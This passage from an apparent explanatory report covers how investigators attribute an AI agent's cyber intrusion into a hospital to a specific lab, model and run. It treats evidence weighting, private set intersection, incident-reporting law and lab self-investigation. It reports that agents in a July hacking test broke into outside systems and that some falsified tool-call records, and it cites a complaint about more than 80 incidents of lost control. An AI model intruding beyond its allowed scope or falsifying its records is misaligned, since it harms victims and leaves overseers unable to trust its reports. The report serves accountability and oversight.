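Suppose the agent came from one of 100 labs, all equally likely, so the odds for any one lab are 1 to 99. The probabilities in the next table are invented for the example.

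| Indicator found | If its agent attacked | If it didn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability that this lab is the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed token | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 3.9% |
| Internal password | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 8,000 | 98.8% |
| Both, if independent | 0.64 | 0.00002 | 32,000 | 99.7% |

The 0.8 is below 1 because the lab's logs may have gaps. The 0.2 is high because agents at many labs might come across the same public token. The result for the internal password depends mostly on the 0.0001, which is the hardest number to estimate. If the true figure were 0.001, the probability would fall to 89 per cent.

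Multiplying the ratios is a mistake if the indicators came from one source. Suppose the lab's records contain five of the hospital's tokens, all copied from one public file. Multiplying five ratios of 4 gives 1,024, which would raise the probability for this lab to 91 per cent. But an innocent agent that had found the file would hold all five tokens, so the probability should stay at 3.9 per cent. The correct ratio for a second indicator B, once investigators have found A, is

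P(B, given A and an attack by this lab's agent) / P(B, given A and no such attack)

When A and B come from the same file, both probabilities are close to 1, so B adds almost no evidence. In July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a single public dataset. If each credential were counted as separate evidence with a ratio of 4, together they would multiply the odds by 268 million.

Internal secrets from one configuration file are not independent pieces of evidence, nor are three news reports that repeat one company's list of addresses. A password from a hospital's server and a query from its database log are better evidence together, because somebody who found the password would be unlikely to know the query.

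### Comparing records without revealing them

The hospital may not want to send working passwords or patients' names to a company it suspects. The lab can't let the hospital read its customers' transcripts, so both could hash their indicators and compare the hashes instead.

Hashing protects a long random password, because nobody can try every possibility, but it doesn't protect an IP address. IPv4, the older and still common kind, has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and a computer that tests a billion hashes a second can try them all in less than five seconds. Hostnames, user names and ordinary commands are also guessable. A keyed hash keeps outsiders from guessing, but the hospital and the lab both need the key to compare records, so each can still guess the other's indicators.

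Private set intersection solves this problem by letting two parties find the items they have in common without revealing the rest. In one version, both parties convert each indicator into a number by the same public method. Each party also picks a secret power. The example below uses a power of 3 for the hospital and 5 for the lab, and keeps only the remainder after division by 23.

| Step | Hospital's password | Hospital's hostname | Lab's password | Lab's file hash |
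|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 4 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| After the owner applies its power | 18 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| After the other party applies its power | 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 |

The hospital sends 18 and 16 to the lab. The lab raises them to the fifth power and returns 3 and 6 in the same order, together with its own 12 and 4. The hospital raises 12 and 4 to the third power and gets 3 and 18. Both lists now contain 3, so the hospital knows the lab has the same password. Equal indicators end up equal because the order of the two powers doesn't affect the result.

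Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out the secret powers. The lab can't test its guesses against the hospital's 18 and 16, because it doesn't know the hospital's power. But either party can put guesses into its own list. A hospital that submitted every possible IP address would learn all the addresses on the lab's list, so the lab should limit how many items it accepts. The method also can't detect a lab that leaves the password off its list.

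A trusted third party, such as a security company or a government cyber agency, could do more. If the hospital and the lab both gave it their records, its staff could read the surrounding text and see, for example, that the password first appeared in a customer's prompt. But one organisation would then hold sensitive records from both sides.

Google and Apple already use private set intersection to check people's saved passwords against leaked ones. Using it to compare a hacking victim's records with an AI lab's is only a proposal. OpenAI and Hugging Face simply told each other what they had found. Security companies and government agencies routinely compare indicators from several victims, but a standing service that also searched AI labs' transcripts would be new.

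### Who can demand records

A lab may refuse to compare anything. The table summarises the main legal powers as of December 2026.

| Law or power | What it can require | Deadline | Does it cover an unreleased model under test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | automatic logs, kept for at least six months, and reports of serious incidents | 15 days for most incidents, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | generally no |
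| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | records and reports of serious incidents | "without undue delay" | probably not, if the lab never releases it |
| California's SB 53 | reports of critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | yes, if the model is large enough |
| Subpoena or court order | existing records that are relevant to the case | set in the order | yes |

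The EU AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring. An agent in a hacking test isn't a high-risk system, so the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the rules from August 2026, to December 2027 in most cases, matters little here.

The duties for general-purpose models fit this case more closely. A voluntary code of practice adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. But the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so the internal model behind most of the July intrusion probably falls outside it. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but OpenAI was running it in a private test without its usual safeguards, and it is unclear how the Act applies to that situation.

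The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers internal use. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including unreleased models. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

The gap is in the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Deception also counts if a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, except during a developer's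 test designed to produce such behaviour.

Deception is the most likely reason an intrusion like the one in July, which had no reported injuries, would have to be reported. Some agents falsified tool-call records, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But a lawyer could dispute whether small falsifications showed enough added risk. If the incident qualified, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report would have been due by 4 August.

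A report under SB 53 only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The law doesn't require a lab to log its agents' actions, keep transcripts or tell the victim. The public can't get the reports under the state's public records law. Every developer of such models has to report, but the fine of up to $1 million applies only to those above the revenue threshold.

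SB 53 can still create a logging duty indirectly. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical incidents, and the state can fine them for failing to follow it. A lab that promised in its framework to keep every transcript for a year would have a legal reason to do so.

Investigators usually need a subpoena or a court order to get the records themselves. The California Department of Justice announced at the end of September that it had served such a subpoena on OpenAI (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, notes reports that a federal inquiry into several AI developers was likely to escalate. The hospital could sue and ask a court to order the lab to produce its logs, but it would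 first need some reason to name that lab.

Obtaining records from another country takes longer. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, one country can ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities obtain data that a provider controls even if the provider stores it abroad. A foreign hospital can ask a US federal court to order a company in the court's district to supply evidence for a case in the hospital's own country. Within the EU, rules in force since August 2026 let authorities in one country send an order directly to a service provider in another, which normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. Those rules concern data from services offered to users, so they are more likely to help investigators get records about a relay at a hosting company than a lab's internal test logs.

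### When the lab investigates itself

The usual objection to these comparisons is that the lab searches its own logs and may have reason to prefer finding nothing. It chooses the search terms, decides what to hand over and could delete a transcript. If the lab reports no match, the hospital can't tell whether it searched carefully and reported truthfully.

A lab's published account may also be incomplete. The headline of Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasts the two companies' accounts in late July, although OpenAI published a long technical report a month later. In November, California sued OpenAI over the incident. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only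 27 publicly. The two totals may be based on different definitions.

One reply is that outside investigators can examine the records. Greenblatt and the METR staff received the agents' transcripts to analyse and took no payment from OpenAI apart from free computing credits. They used one of OpenAI's own models for most of the reading and inspected only a few passages themselves. Even so, they found the large gap in the first set of transcripts, and OpenAI then supplied more. An internal review might never have made that gap public.

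But OpenAI set many of the terms. It chose the period under investigation, and the agreed questions did not cover the quality of its own inquiry. The investigators could request data but couldn't retrieve it directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited raw quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redaction.

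Outside access therefore works best when the lab can't choose the evidence. Investigators could run their own searches on a complete copy of the logs and check that copy against hashes the lab had deposited elsewhere before the incident. The details the hospital held back would give them another check. A lab could agree to this in advance, but if it refused, only a court or regulator could compel it.

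### Saying how sure you are

Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree. They separate the technical question of how an intrusion worked, the operational question of what the attack and attacker look like, and the strategic question of who is responsible and why. They expect uncertainty to grow as an investigation moves from technical to political questions. A single phrase such as "high confidence" hides these differences in certainty.

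For an AI agent, investigators can apply the same idea by giving a separate probability for the machine, operator, model and run. A statement about the attack on the hospital might look like this, with invented figures:

| Question | Conclusion | Probability | Basis | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | the lab's proxy | 95% | the shop's log and the egress log agree on time and port | evidence of another route into the shop |
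| Operator | the lab | 99% | the hospital's internal password appears in a transcript from before it became public | an earlier leak of the password |
| Model | one checkpoint of the internal model | 97% | the model server's records | a mistake in the checkpoint's label |
| Run | run 614 | 78% | its transcript contains the query | another run that sent the same query |

Investigators can be more certain of the operator than of the first machine here, because the password links the hospital to the lab without any evidence from the relays. When the lab shares its logs, certainty needn't fall at each level the way Rid and Buchanan expect.

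The statement should make clear whether a probability depends on an earlier answer. In the table, the investigators are 98 per cent sure of the checkpoint if they are right about the operator. Multiplying this by their 99 per cent confidence about the operator gives the 97 per cent shown. They are 80 per cent sure of the run if they are right about the checkpoint, so their overall confidence about the run is 78 per cent. Motive and legal responsibility need their own statements, probably in words, because a transcript may show what an agent was trying to do without establishing who is legally responsible.

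Numbers can also give a false impression of precision. Rid and Buchanan warn that "abstraction can conceal a lack of insight", so investigators should give their reasons beside each figure. If they can't justify a number, they should say they don't know. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have named the hijacked sandbox with high confidence and listed the operator and the model as unknown.
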